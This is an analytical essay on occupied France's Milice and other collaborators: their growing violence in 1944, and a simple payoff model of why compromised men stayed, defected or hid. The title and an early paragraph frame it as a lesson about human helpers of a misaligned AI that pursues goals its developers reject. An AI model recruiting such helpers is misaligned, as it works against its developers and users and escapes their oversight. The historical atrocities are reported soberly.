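# Why some Nazi collaborators fought on as Germany lost, and what this suggests about people who help a misaligned AI

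## Occupied France, its collaborators and the turn of the war

Germany occupied France from 1940 to 1944, and many French people worked with the occupier in some way. As the war turned against Germany from late 1942, most of them began to draw back. They resigned, went quiet, hid or joined the other side. But a small core took on more of the policing and fighting as Germany's position got worse. When the Allies freed France in the summer of 1944, some of them left with the retreating Germans and carried on until 1945.

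Fighting on for the losing side seems odd, because someone who expects the other side to win has good reason to switch, preferably while he still has something to offer the winners. *Historical Dictionary of World War II France* (Gordon, 1998) describes several people near the top who did switch. Admiral François Darlan led France's collaborationist government until April 1942. When Allied troops landed in French North Africa that November, he ordered his forces to resist them, but within a week he had gone over to the Allies. An assassin killed him on Christmas Eve. Maurice Couve de Murville, a finance official, negotiated with the Germans for more than two years, joined the Allied side in North Africa in 1943, and later spent ten years as France's foreign minister.

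A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might need human helpers. A helper who had already done something punishable could face a similar choice of whether to stop and own up or keep going. How much we can learn about that choice from the French case depends on who the collaborators were and what they could have known at each point about how the war was going.

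### The armistice, Vichy and the two zones

Germany beat France in about six weeks in May and June 1940. Marshal Philippe Pétain, the hero of Verdun in the First World War, became premier on 16 June and asked for an armistice the next day. On 10 July the French parliament, meeting in the town of Vichy, voted him full powers. He replaced the Republic with an authoritarian regime, the "French State", which historians usually call Vichy.

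The armistice cut the country in two. German troops held the north and the Atlantic coast, with about 24 million people and most of the heavy industry. Vichy kept an unoccupied zone in the south, roughly two-fifths of the country, with about 16 million people. In theory Vichy also governed the north, but the Germans allowed it little authority there. Germany also annexed Alsace and Lorraine, and Italy held some territory in the south-east.

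Vichy had some room for manoeuvre at first, which Gordon attributes to the unoccupied zone, an undefeated fleet at Toulon and an overseas empire second in size only to Britain's. Vichy lost all three in November 1942. The Allies landed in French North Africa on 8 November, the Germans marched into the unoccupied zone on 11 November, and the French navy sank its own ships at Toulon on 27 November to keep them out of German hands. Pétain's government stayed in office, but it had almost nothing left to bargain with.

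Opposition had started small. General Charles de Gaulle set up the Free French in London in June 1940, and separate Resistance groups formed inside France. The Communist Party gave them strong support after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. In 1943 Vichy, under German pressure, began drafting young men to work in Germany, and many of them fled to the countryside instead. The armed bands that formed there were called the Maquis.

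### What counted as collaboration

Pétain brought the word "collaboration" into use when he announced, after meeting Hitler in October 1940, that France would collaborate. People have since applied it to very different behaviour, from selling cement to the German army to joining the SS, so it helps to distinguish between kinds of collaboration.

The most common response to the occupation was to accommodate it and get on with life and business. In *Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944*, Lemmes (2008) studied companies, particularly in construction, and found that the great majority adapted to the new circumstances. Firms that worked for Germany out of real commitment were about as rare as firms that properly resisted. Lemmes uses "collaboration" only for cooperation that was at least partly voluntary and went beyond finding a way to live with the occupier.

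The Vichy government practised what the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann called state collaboration, which he distinguished in 1968 from collaborationism. According to a summary of his view in EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, state collaboration rested on necessity. A government worked with the occupier to keep order and the economy going, which both wanted. Collaborationism was the deliberate choice of individuals who acted from conviction and wanted Germany to win.

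State collaboration also did serious harm. Vichy passed its first anti-Jewish statute in October 1940, and in July 1942 French police rounded up some 13,000 Jews in Paris. EHNE points out that a crime on the scale of the Holocaust was possible only with the help of governments and individuals across Europe. For much of the occupation, the Germans preferred to deal with state officials, and had little use for the enthusiasts as long as the established elites cooperated and kept order.

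Few French people joined the movements that backed collaboration. Historians who surveyed the country department by department (roughly, county by county) in the 1970s put membership at about 0.3 per cent of the population, according to Berrardelli (2024), in *Le Service d'ordre légionnaire et la Milice de Toulouse-Pyrénées*. In a country of 40 million, that is roughly 120,000 people, mostly men and mostly in towns.

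Hoffmann's two kinds of collaboration are not sharply separated in practice, as both EHNE and Lemmes say. Lemmes gives armed collaboration as the example of the two kinds feeding into each other. The Milice, the paramilitary force at the centre of this history, had features of both. A French law created it and the head of the French government was its formal chief, but the man who actually ran it came to want a German victory.

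### Joseph Darnand and the road to the Milice

That man was Joseph Darnand, and little in his early record suggested that he would one day wear a German uniform. He came from a peasant family in Coligny, a village near the Jura mountains, and started work as a cabinet-maker's assistant. In the First World War he became a sergeant at 21 and made his name by breaking through the German lines in broad daylight, as Alary (2023) recounts in *Joseph Darnand*. A wartime American intelligence file, which the CIA later released, credits him with seven citations. President Raymond Poincaré called him an "artisan of victory", an accolade that Gordon says he shared only with Marshal Foch and the premier, Georges Clemenceau. But the army did not give him a place at an officers' school, and in Alary's account he saw himself as a hero unjustly turned away.

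Between the wars Darnand ran a trucking business in Nice and joined a series of far-right organisations, beginning with the royalist Action Française. He got tired of its inaction and moved on to the Cagoule, a secret society that planned a coup and carried out bombings and murders. An informant told the Americans that he had used his lorries to smuggle guns from Italy. The authorities arrested him before the war and later released him.

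In 1939 he volunteered again, aged 42, and led a raiding unit on the Maginot Line, the fortified front facing Germany. After one patrol he brought back his best friend's body under fire, and in March 1940 the magazine *Match* put him on its cover. The Germans captured him in June, but he escaped and went home to Nice.

There he organised the local branch of the Légion française des combattants, Pétain's official veterans' association. In Nice in 1941, he started the Service d'ordre légionnaire (SOL), an activist force within the Legion. Mussolini wanted Nice for Italy, and Berrardelli thinks Darnand at first saw the SOL as a way of resisting the Italians. Vichy made the SOL official across the southern zone early in 1942.

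The SOL was selective, taking only volunteers who were French by birth, already members of the Legion and normally between 20 and 45. It barred Jews and anyone who had belonged to a secret society. The second rule was aimed at Freemasons, though Darnand himself had belonged to a secret society, the Cagoule. Recruits served a trial period of one to three months and had to accept a 21-point programme. EHRI's *Service d'Ordre Légionnaire*, an entry in a guide to Holocaust archives, describes the programme as openly antisemitic and anti-democratic. In his home department, Darnand recruited close to 2,000 of the Legion's 67,000 members into the SOL, about 3 per cent.

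In March 1942, one could still imagine Darnand joining the Allies. An informant described him to American intelligence as a "damned good fighter if he could be with us", and added that de Gaulle probably wouldn't win him over. By August he was talking in Lyon about sending SOL men to fight on the Eastern Front.

On 30 January 1943 Vichy turned the SOL into the Milice française ("French Militia"), a separate organisation for keeping order. Pierre Laval, the head of the government, was its president on paper, but Darnand ran it as secretary-general. It was confined to the southern zone until the Germans let it into the north in January 1944. Its armed branch, the Franc-Garde, dates from June 1943 and took men aged 18 to 45. Some guards served full-time and lived in barracks, while others kept their jobs and turned out when called.

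### How big the Milice was

Estimates of the Milice's size vary widely, mostly because they count different things. *La milice* (Azéma, 1990), a study based on archives, estimates that the Milice mobilised up to 30,000 people. This figure is best treated as a ceiling, and it includes people who did very little. *Miliciens et miliciennes en sortie de guerre* (Vandenhelsken, 2020) puts the active membership at no more than 15,000 across both zones, with about 5,000 in the Franc-Garde in June 1944. The usual figure for armed men, associated with *Histoire de la milice* (Giolitto, 1997), is a little over 8,000. The gap between 5,000 and 8,000 may reflect different ways of counting part-timers, but this is a guess.

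The Milice had, at most, about one active member for every 2,700 people in France. It was unarmed at first. Giolitto's history dates its first weapons to November 1943, when the Resistance had already been attacking its members for months.

### The rival parties and the volunteers for the Eastern Front

Darnand's organisation grew out of Vichy, but the other main collaborationist groups were based in occupied Paris. They spent much of their energy quarrelling with each other and attacking Vichy as half-hearted.

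Two parties mattered most. Jacques Doriot, a former Communist, led the Parti populaire français (PPF). Marcel Déat, a former Socialist member of parliament, led the Rassemblement national populaire (RNP), which he had founded in February 1941 with Eugène Deloncle, the former head of the Cagoule. Déat pushed Deloncle out within the year. Deloncle was among France's most committed collaborationists, yet he came to expect a German defeat and made contact with the British. Gestapo agents killed him in January 1944 when they came to arrest him.

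The parties also supplied men for German service. The Legion of French Volunteers Against Bolshevism (LVF) was founded in July 1941, just after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and fought on the Eastern Front as part of the German army. Doriot went with it. In 1943 the Waffen-SS, the armed force of the SS, began accepting Frenchmen. The recruiting campaign ran in the press and on the radio from that summer until the day of the Normandy landings, and Audiat notes in *La Milice et la Waffen S.S* that volunteers swore loyalty to Hitler personally. In the autumn of 1944 the Germans merged what remained of these units with men from the Milice who had fled to Germany, forming a French Waffen-SS brigade that became known as Charlemagne.

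Some party members also signed up for German service inside France. Chemins de mémoire's *Selbstschutzpolizei*, an article on a French government history site, describes an auxiliary police force that the German security services formed from the Paris parties in 1944. The force remained small. Its first regional units, each with about fifteen men under a German officer, went into action in May, a month before the Allies landed.

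### From Stalingrad to the German surrender

Gordon's chronology supplies most of the dates in this table.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January 1943 | Vichy creates the Milice |
| 2 February 1943 | The German forces at Stalingrad surrender |
| July 1943 | The Allies land in Sicily and Mussolini falls; Vichy allows Frenchmen to join the Waffen-SS |
| August 1943 | Darnand takes an officer's rank in the SS |
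| September 1943 | Italy leaves the war and German troops take over its zone in south-eastern France |
| October 1943 | Free French troops and local resisters complete the liberation of Corsica, and purges of collaborators follow |
| January 1944 | Darnand takes charge of all French police forces; the Milice expands into the northern zone |
| 6 June 1944 | The Allies land in Normandy |
| 15 August 1944 | The Allies land in Provence, on the Mediterranean coast |
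| 20 August 1944 | The Germans move Pétain and Laval east to Belfort |
| 25 August 1944 | The German garrison in Paris surrenders |
| 8 September 1944 | Pétain arrives at Sigmaringen in southern Germany, soon the seat of a French government in exile |
| 15 September 1944 | De Gaulle's government sets up special courts for collaborators, the legal side of the purge known as the *épuration* |
| 23 November 1944 | Allied troops free Strasbourg |
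| December 1944 | Germany launches its last big western offensive, in the Ardennes |
| February 1945 | The Charlemagne brigade becomes a division, at least in name |
| 2 May 1945 | The Berlin garrison surrenders |
| 8 May 1945 | The war in Europe ends |

The Milice was three days old when the fighting at Stalingrad stopped, so its members can't have joined it in 1940, when Germany seemed to be winning, and then found themselves stuck. Even the men who came from the SOL joined after the Allied landings in North Africa, which, according to Gordon, had made many French people realize that Germany might lose.

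Germany's defeat was still uncertain in early 1943. Gordon adds that some collaborationists still imagined a reconquered French empire inside a German-led Europe until the Allies invaded Sicily that July. A man who was still in the Milice in June 1944 had much less reason to doubt that Germany would lose.

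## The Milice's violence in 1944

The Milice had an anthem and a weekly newspaper well before it had guns. By August 1944, when the Allies freed southern France, its members had murdered two former ministers, tortured prisoners in country houses and hunted resisters alongside German troops. Whether this amounts to radicalisation depends on what one counts. Four changes in conduct seem relevant:

- More killings.
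- A wider choice of victims, including people who had never fought the Milice or helped anyone who did.
- Less legal form, meaning fewer trials, or trials with less chance of acquittal.
- More initiative, meaning violence that no German had ordered.

Many members left the Milice in 1943 and 1944. If they were mostly the moderates, a rise on all four would show that the organisation had become more extreme, but not that any individual member had.

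It is also hard to know which crimes to count as the Milice's. Vandenhelsken notes that people came to use the word "milicien" for any armed collaborator, whether or not he belonged to the Milice. According to the catalogue summary of Giolitto's history, people still blame the Milice for others' crimes as well as its own. The Milice carried out many killings jointly with the Germans, and the surviving figures often count the two groups' killings together.

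### New powers from January 1944

On 1 January 1944 Darnand became secretary-general for the maintenance of order, an appointment the Germans had pressed for and Laval backed. He took charge of the national police, the gendarmerie, the riot squads, the Paris police, the prisons and, according to Chemins de mémoire, even the fire services. Five days later Philippe Henriot, another milicien and Vichy's best-known broadcaster, took over information and propaganda. On 14 June Darnand was promoted to secretary of state for the interior.

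The Germans promoted him because they wanted a reliable man in charge of the French police. They expected an Allied landing at any time and had lost confidence in Pétain.

A law of 20 January created courts martial under Darnand's control to try people caught killing, or trying to kill, with weapons or explosives in support of "terrorist" activity. Darnand's office picked three judges for each court, and they heard the case without a defence lawyer. If they thought guilt was clear, a firing squad shot the prisoner at once, with no appeal. The special courts that Vichy set up in 1941 had also ruled out appeals, but they had allowed the accused a lawyer. In Ariège, a department in the Pyrenees, Berrardelli found that a 61-year-old priest, Raphaël Baurès, acted as the court martial's investigating judge. Baurès was also an inspector in the Milice's intelligence branch, the second service, and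 was responsible for the treatment of dozens of its prisoners.

Miliciens also took over parts of the administration. Some became prefects or sub-prefects, who represented the government in each department and district. Others joined the prison service. One of them, Joseph Schivo, became director of Eysses prison in south-western France, where Vichy held about 1,200 political prisoners.

### Eysses, Glières and the Vercors

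The prisoners at Eysses tried to break out together on 19 February 1944. They captured Schivo but couldn't get past the guards outside, and they gave up after he promised no reprisals. Darnand came to the prison. On 23 February a court martial sentenced twelve prisoners to death, and a firing squad shot them the same day. At the end of May, Vichy handed most of the others to the Germans, who deported them to Dachau. About 400 of them died.

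In 1943 a milicien who wanted a resister dead had to murder him or denounce him to somebody with more authority. By February 1944 the Milice's chief had new powers, and at Eysses he ran the prison and picked the judges.

The Milice was less effective in open fighting. About 450 maquisards had gathered on the Glières plateau in the Alps to receive weapons by parachute. From February, Vichy surrounded them with police and several hundred men of the Franc-Garde. The miliciens attacked and failed. German mountain troops took over on 26 March, and the maquisards scattered that night. More than a hundred of them died, mostly during the manhunt that followed. The Milice was much more useful to the Germans in that manhunt, because its men spoke French and had local informers.

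Henri Canton, a milicien from the Toulouse region, had died on 22 February in one of the earlier attacks. Vichy gave him a posthumous Legion of Honour, which few miliciens received, and Berrardelli describes him as a martyr for the Milice of his region.

Much the same happened in the Vercors, a larger plateau near Grenoble. In April a Milice column under Raoul Dagostini spent about a week there, burning farms, torturing people for information and having three local men shot. The maquis survived this operation, but the Germans broke it in July with several thousand troops, some landed by glider. More than 800 resisters and civilians died in the German attack.

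The Milice showed little initiative in these operations. It chose some of its own targets in the Vercors in April, but in both places the Germans did most of the killing and would probably have attacked without French help.

### Four political murders

The murders of well-known people are better evidence, since we know more about who decided on them.

Victor Basch, a Jew, was president of the League of Human Rights and a founder of the Popular Front, the left-wing alliance that had governed France in the 1930s. On 10 January 1944, miliciens under Joseph Lécussan, the Milice's regional chief in Lyon, took Basch and his wife Hélène from their home. A German security police officer accompanied the miliciens, who drove the couple, both about 80, out of the city and shot them. They left a note presenting the murder as a reply to terrorism.

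The Vichy regime had held Jean Zay, the Popular Front's former education minister, in prison since 1940. On 20 June 1944 three miliciens arrived at the prison in Riom with papers for his transfer. They drove him to a wood near Vichy, killed him and hid the body, which hunters found in 1946.

Eight days later, members of the Resistance dressed as miliciens got into Henriot's ministry in Paris and shot him dead. Miliciens took revenge in several towns. In Lyon, Paul Touvier, who ran the second service there, selected seven Jewish prisoners, and his men shot them at the cemetery wall in Rillieux on the morning of 29 June. Touvier spared an eighth prisoner, Louis Goudard, who was in the Resistance but wasn't Jewish. The seven, whom HistoryNet calls hostages, had no known connection with Henriot's death, 400 kilometres away.

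Georges Mandel, a Jewish former interior minister, had been a prisoner in Germany. The Germans sent him back to Paris and handed him to the Milice. On 7 July a milicien called Jean Mansuy shot him in the forest of Fontainebleau.

The Milice was killing people who posed no danger to it. Basch was very old, Zay and Mandel had been locked up for years, and the seven at Rillieux were killed for being Jewish. But Hélène Basch, killed in January, was about as far from being a combatant as anyone the Milice killed later, so it is hard to argue from these four cases that its choice of victims kept widening during 1944.

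None of the four was given even a court martial, although the Milice had been able to use courts martial since 20 January and these hardly ever acquitted anyone it wanted to kill. Zay's murderers used official papers only to get him out of prison.

German involvement varied. A German officer was present at Basch's arrest, and Mandel's murder needed German cooperation. It is not clear that anyone outside the Milice wanted Zay dead at that moment. Touvier later said that the German police in Lyon had demanded many more victims and that he had bargained the number down to seven. He had an obvious motive for saying so, and many historians doubt that the Germans gave any such order.

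### Saint-Amand-Montrond, June to August 1944

The best-studied case of hostage-taking happened in Saint-Amand-Montrond, a small town in central France. The literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov reconstructed it almost scene by scene in a book. *A French Tragedy* (Publishers Weekly, 1996) summarises the book's plot.

It began on 6 June, the day of the Normandy landings, when local resisters thought liberation had come and seized the town. According to Kurzweil (2000), in an essay that discusses the book, they easily defeated the local miliciens, some of whom were their relatives. The next day the resisters realised the Germans still controlled the region. They fled with eight miliciens and several women as hostages, though Kurzweil says there may have been as many as twenty hostages. One of the women was Simone Bout de l'An, whose husband Francis was among the most senior men in the Milice.

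The reprisals started at once. TracesOfWar's *Memorial Executions Saint-Amand-Montrond* describes a memorial in the town that marks where a firing squad shot local people on 8 June. Bout de l'An then warned the resisters that unless they released his wife and the other women, he would start shooting their friends and families.

Civilian leaders from the town negotiated at length with both sides and got the women exchanged. The affair could have ended there without further deaths, but the resisters were on the run and still held the captured miliciens. Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Jean-Pierre May* (2008) records that one member of the resisters' company, who had been 14 in 1940, was arrested in the neighbouring department on 19 July and later died in Germany. With German troops closing in, the resisters could not easily guard their prisoners, and a lieutenant, Georges Chaillaud, had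 the miliciens hanged.

Lécussan, who had killed the Basches in January, was by then sub-prefect of Saint-Amand. In late July he and the German police from Bourges rounded up about 70 Jews in and around the town. Most were refugees from Alsace and Lorraine who had lived there for years. The killers took some of them to an abandoned farm at Guerry, threw them down wells and dropped rocks on top of them. JTA's *Jewish Refugees Were Buried Alive in Wells by Germans in France* (1945), an early news report, lists an 85-year-old, a 76-year-old retired colonel and 18-year-old Colette Strauss among the dead. A man who had escaped went looking for his wife, and his search led to the bodies.

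Accounts differ on how many people died. Publishers Weekly gives nearly 70, and Kurzweil gives 70. JTA reported 35 bodies, and a United States Holocaust Memorial Museum photo caption gives 36. The figure of about 70 is probably the number of people arrested, and 36 the number murdered at the wells.

They also disagree about the order of events, which matters more for understanding the causes. In Publishers Weekly's summary, the resisters hanged the miliciens and Lécussan then took revenge on the Jews. But Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Georges Chaillaud* (2008) estimates the date of the hangings as 24 July, and JTA dates the round-up to the night of 22–23 July. If both dates are right, the round-up can't have been revenge for the hangings. In Kirkus Reviews (1996), the miliciens instead seized the Jews to force the return of the hostages. The round-up could still have been revenge if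 the hangings took place two or three days earlier than the museum estimates. The arrest on 19 July shows that the Germans were already chasing the company by then, which makes a slightly earlier date plausible.

Yad Vashem dates Colette Strauss's death to 8 August, more than two weeks after the round-up. Someone kept her prisoner all that time and then had her killed, so even if the motive was revenge, this wasn't a single burst of rage.

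Todorov presents the events as a tragedy in which each step led to the next with "an implacable rigor". Kirkus Reviews was unsure that readers would accept this, and there is good reason not to. The exchange of the women shows that both sides could stop when they wanted something from each other. Nothing in the conflict between the Milice and the resisters required killing elderly Jewish refugees. Lécussan picked them because he hated Jews and they were easy to find. Before joining the Milice's leadership in Lyon, he had run Vichy's office for Jewish affairs in Toulouse.

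The essay in Partisan Review (2000) quotes Todorov's judgement that Lécussan was not a sadist who profited from circumstances but "the logical product of a system". It contrasts this with the objection of the Holocaust scholar Lawrence Langer that nobody had specially ordered acts like burying victims alive, and that individuals chose to commit them. Both points seem partly right. Lécussan could round up 70 people because he was a sub-prefect with armed men and German partners. But another sub-prefect with the same powers might not have used them this way.

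It is also uncertain how much of the operation was the Milice's own initiative. The Holocaust Museum's caption attributes the deaths to the Gestapo alone, while JTA reports that German police and miliciens made the arrests together. It seems likely that Lécussan started the operation and that the Germans carried out much of the killing.

One hostage crisis ended instead in a prisoner exchange. On 12 June resisters kidnapped two miliciens at Astaffort, in the department of Lot-et-Garonne. According to Berrardelli, the Milice sent about 30 men of the Franc-Garde and ten or so members of Doriot's PPF to seize hostages of their own. Resisters ambushed their bus the next day. Ten resisters, four miliciens and one PPF member died in several hours of fighting, and the miliciens captured six resisters. The two sides exchanged prisoners the following evening.

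### The record around Toulouse

Berrardelli's study of the nine departments around Toulouse is more helpful for judging whether violence was rising generally, which famous murders and one well-documented town can't show. It gives execution figures for six of those departments, counting victims of both the Germans and the collaborationist groups. The last column gives the lowest estimate of how many miliciens reported for duty when the Milice mobilised on 8 June.

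| Department | Executions | Miliciens mobilised, June 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Gers | 101 | 90 |
| Ariège | 86 | 60 |
| Hautes-Pyrénées | 76 | 70 |
| Haute-Garonne | 49 | 60 |
| Lot | 47 | 10 to 17 |
| Tarn | 25 | 40 |

Most of these 384 deaths occurred between June 1944 and the liberation of the region in August. In Ariège, 78 of the 86 deaths came in the last months of the occupation. So killing rose steeply while the Milice was shrinking. A German report in March had put the number of miliciens in the region at 3,041, which Berrardelli thinks is too high. At least 630 turned up in June.

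It is unclear how many of the 384 the Milice killed. The Lot had hardly any active miliciens and still had 47 executions, which suggests that the Germans were responsible for a large share everywhere. In the worst massacre in Ariège, on 10 June, miliciens and PPF members joined a Waffen-SS division, Das Reich, in attacking a maquis at Betchat. The maquisards escaped, and the attackers killed 42 men, women and children from nearby villages. Any count of killings the Milice took part in should include these deaths, but the Milice may not have made the decision to kill the villagers.

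At Roquefixade, also in Ariège, the Milice had a larger role. On 6 July about 120 miliciens, with riot police, attacked a company of 70 young resisters. Sixteen resisters and two miliciens died. Ariège did not have enough miliciens for operations like this, so the Milice brought in almost 90 from other departments. Berrardelli attributes these reinforcements to Robert Pincemin, who had led the Milice in both Ariège and Haute-Garonne since April.

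The execution figures leave out much of the Milice's violence. Its second service had 47 inspectors in the region and dozens of ordinary agents. They held about 50 prisoners at the château of Ferron in Lot-et-Garonne, beat them with clubs and whips, and gave them electric shocks in a bath. Jacques Villate, the Franc-Garde's doctor, tried to restrain the torturers and carried letters for the prisoners until the head of the service threatened him.

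The Milice targeted many people outside the Resistance. In one department, the second service's files covered about 100 communists, 50 Gaullists and 300 Jews. In Tarn-et-Garonne, a 67-year-old retired milicien gave his chief a list of local Jews. The chief passed it to the Germans, who arrested more than thirty people between March and June. The Milice had handed over 42 of the 106 people deported from Ariège in 1944.

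Some of the Milice's violence was robbery. On 23 July, three weeks before the Allies landed in Provence, miliciens in Lot-et-Garonne arrested Jean Silberstein and told him to pay 100,000 francs or be sent to Germany. He had 5,000. Paul Pacaud, the Milice's departmental secretary, tried six more times to get the rest, and recorded the money as a gift to the Milice's welfare fund. Elsewhere miliciens emptied a garage of goods worth over 500,000 francs, and took hams, rabbits and 60 litres of wine from villages that had fed the maquis. They didn't need German orders to do this, and the robberies are some of the clearest evidence in the region that miliciens acted on their own initiative, though the motive looks more like greed than a growing commitment to the cause.

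The Resistance was killing miliciens too. Berrardelli counts at least 84 assassinated in the region by August 1944, plus several dozen failed attempts. Only 18 miliciens died in combat there.

### Defeat, attacks or new powers?

Three explanations for the rise in violence are worth testing, and each implies different timing. Miliciens may have grown more violent because they expected to lose, because they were retaliating against the Resistance, or because they had gained the weapons and authority to do what they already wanted to do.

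If expected defeat was the main cause of the Milice's violence, the violence should have risen as the war news got worse. The news in 1943 was often bad, especially from Italy, but the Milice killed few people that summer. This test is flawed, though, because the Milice had no weapons then, and its members couldn't have done much however desperate they felt.

Resistance attacks alone don't explain the Milice's violence either. They started in the spring of 1943, months before the violence became serious.

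The timing of the violence fits the arrival of weapons better. The Milice got its first guns in November 1943, and on 2 December miliciens in Toulouse murdered Maurice Sarraut, a newspaper owner and former senator. The Basches died nine days after Darnand took over the police. The courts martial, Eysses and Glières all followed by the end of March, more than two months before the Normandy landings. Successful operations also brought the Milice more weapons. One young spy for the second service, Marc Lomière, helped uncover five arms dumps between January and June 1944, and the Milice handed several tonnes of captured weapons to its men in the department.

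Attacks explain some crimes very well. The Rillieux shootings came a day after Henriot's death, and Touvier's men would probably not have shot those seven people that morning if Henriot had lived. But Zay was murdered eight days before Henriot died, so revenge for Henriot can't have been the motive. Both Giolitto and Berrardelli think that attacks made miliciens more violent, which is unsurprising given at least 84 assassinations in one region. We don't have a month-by-month count of attacks and reprisals, which might show which side tended to act first.

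The steepest rise came in June 1944, but its timing does little to help us choose between the three explanations, because all of them predict a jump that month. The landings made a German defeat far more likely, but they also set off a wave of Resistance attacks, brought the Milice's part-timers into barracks and sent German divisions through the countryside.

Comparing places helps a little in explaining the violence. There were four times as many executions in the Gers as in the Tarn, and Berrardelli notes relative moderation in the Basses-Pyrénées. Everyone in the south heard the same war news, so expected defeat can't explain these differences by itself. Local commanders, the strength of the maquis and the routes of German units can probably explain them.

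Expected defeat may have mattered more indirectly, by leaving the violent work to the few people still willing to do it, without necessarily making any of them more violent. The Germans promoted Darnand because they were preparing for a landing. As ordinary policemen lost the will to fight the Resistance, the Milice took on more of the work. Pierre Marty, who directed the police in Toulouse, relied on miliciens because the regular forces were reluctant, and in May he praised the Milice to his police chiefs as a precious ally. In June, 17 policemen went over to the Resistance, and the prefect of the Lot called up 11 miliciens to replace them, but only two reported for duty.

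I think the Milice's new weapons and powers best explain when the violence began, while Resistance attacks best explain particular reprisals. The timing gives little direct support to the idea that despair about the war drove miliciens to kill, though it doesn't rule it out.

Similar violence happened in Belgium, so it was not peculiar to France. The Rexists, Belgium's main French-speaking fascist party, had armed guards and men in many town halls, but they had nothing like Darnand's powers, with no national police force or courts. On 17 August 1944 resisters ambushed the Rexist mayor of Greater Charleroi, Oswald Englebin, at Courcelles, and killed him with his wife and son. Rexists burned houses and seized local notables, including a senior priest, Canon Pierre Harmignie. By the next morning they had killed 27 people. Allied troops reached the area about two weeks later. An armed group therefore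 did not need control of the state to carry out a massacre after a colleague's murder, even when its own side was about to lose.

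## Burned bridges and the choice to stay

By August 1944, a milicien who had tortured prisoners or shot hostages could expect little mercy from the other side. The core stayed partly because they had done too much to go back, but this explains less of their behaviour than it first seems to.

### What it means to burn a bridge

An army that crosses a river and burns the bridge behind it can't retreat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling explained why this can help the army. An enemy who expects the army to run may keep advancing, but once he knows the bridge is gone, he has to decide whether to attack an army that can only fight. One of Schelling's examples is Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, who moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Communist-held mainland. Evacuating them under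 fire would have been very hard, so the Communists had to assume the troops would resist.

For this to work, you have to give up the option before the clash, and your opponent has to know it. Most collaborators burned their bridges differently. A milicien who shot a prisoner probably wasn't trying to convince the Resistance that he would never surrender. He lost his way back as a side effect, and he got no strategic benefit from it, since the Resistance kept attacking miliciens. So a burned bridge here means any past act that makes it impossible or very hard to return to the other side.

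Other things can also keep people in a losing cause, and they look similar from the outside:

- Someone may carry on because he has already given up so much for the cause, such as his job or his friends. This is sunk-cost reasoning, and it is usually a mistake, because carrying on won't bring those things back.
- Someone may change his beliefs to fit what he has done. A man who has beaten a prisoner may find it easier to believe that the prisoner deserved it than to think of himself as a torturer. Psychologists call the discomfort behind this cognitive dissonance.
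- People who have committed crimes together can give each other away, so each has a reason to stop the others leaving. A man bound by shared guilt is afraid of his comrades as well as the enemy.

A believable pardon would help distinguish these motives. A man held only by burned bridges would take it and leave. Sunk costs would still influence a man who was offered a pardon, because it wouldn't return what he had lost. A man who had come to believe that his crimes were right might not think he needed a pardon, and one who was afraid of his comrades would want protection too.

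Nobody offered the whole Milice a pardon, but at least one local leader asked for something close to it. Henri Dabadie, the Milice chief in the Basses-Pyrénées, met a Resistance leader on 12 June 1944. According to Berrardelli, Dabadie proposed that his men join the Resistance in return for an end to any future prosecutions. The Resistance leader wanted them to surrender, and the two reached no deal. Dabadie's condition is what we would expect from someone kept from switching sides mainly by burned bridges, though he led the Milice in a relatively moderate department and may not have been typical.

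### When does staying pay?

A simple model makes the argument more precise. Suppose a collaborator can either stay with his side or defect to the other one. He thinks his own side will win with probability *q*. There are four possible outcomes, and each has some value to him, counting his life, his freedom and whatever else he cares about:

- *W* is the value of having stayed if his side wins.
- *L* is the value of having stayed if it loses.
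- *Dw* is the value of having defected if the side he left wins.
- *Dl* is the value of having defected if the side he left loses.

Staying is worth *qW* + (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and defecting is worth *qDw* + (1 − *q*)*Dl*. If *W* is greater than *Dw* and *Dl* is greater than *L*, staying pays when

*q* > (*Dl* − *L*) / [(*Dl* − *L*) + (*W* − *Dw*)]

The made-up numbers below show how the formula works. Both men would get the same from a German victory, but they can expect different things from a German defeat.

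| | Germany wins | Germany loses |
|---|---|---|
| Minor helper stays | 80 | 20 |
| Minor helper defects | 20 | 60 |
| Killer stays | 80 | 0 |
| Killer defects | 20 | 5 |

The minor helper should defect once he thinks Germany's chance of winning has dropped below 40/(40 + 60), or 40%. For the killer, the threshold is 5/(5 + 60), or about 8%. If both men put Germany's chances at 20%, the minor helper should defect and the killer should stay.

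The killer stays because changing sides would barely improve what happens to him if Germany loses. His prospects are poor either way. At 20%, staying is worth 16 to him and defecting is worth 8, while the minor helper can get 52 by defecting. The choice depends on the gap between *Dl* and *L*, so a man with terrible prospects as a defector can still have good reason to defect if staying to the end would be much worse.

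Even the killer should defect eventually, because his threshold is low but not zero. Someone who thought in the spring of 1945 that Germany had a 2% chance of winning would need another reason to keep fighting, or would have to believe that defecting gained him nothing.

### Nothing more to lose

Burned bridges might also affect how people behave while they stay. Marginal deterrence is the extra punishment that someone risks by committing one more crime, or a worse one. If robbers are hanged just as murderers are, a robber risks no extra punishment by killing a witness. In the example above, a minor helper who murders someone cuts his value as a defector after a German defeat from 60 to 5. Once he has killed, he already faces death, so a second murder would leave him hardly any worse off.

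Allied propaganda may have made this problem worse. Berrardelli quotes a slogan, broadcast daily by the BBC, that called miliciens murderers and promised to shoot them tomorrow. A milicien who took it literally would have expected to be shot for belonging to the Milice, whatever he had done in it. He would have had a reason to leave quickly, but little reason to show restraint if he stayed.

In practice the punishments varied a lot. After the Allies landed in Provence, the Milice in the Hautes-Pyrénées surrendered to a Resistance unit led by army officers. Ordinary miliciens were free to enlist individually, while leaders who had taken part in the repression went before a military tribunal. The tribunal tried 31 men, and 12 were executed, including the Milice's local chief, Colonel Airaud. So even among the men tried, most escaped execution, though they could hardly have known their odds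 beforehand.

The loss of marginal deterrence removes one reason not to commit another murder, but it doesn't explain why someone would want to. This effect is also weaker for someone who hopes to disappear after the war, since every new victim may leave relatives and witnesses who will look for him.

### The third option

The model's main problem is that it has only two choices. A collaborator could also stop turning up, go somewhere nobody knew him and wait.

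Suppose hiding is worth 25 to the killer whoever wins. Staying is worth 80*q* to him, so he should now hide once Germany's chances fall below about 31%, well above the 8% at which he would have defected. The minor helper still defects when Germany is likely to lose, because that is better for him than hiding. So with these numbers, nobody stays once defeat is very likely, because people with little to answer for change sides and people with a lot to answer for hide.

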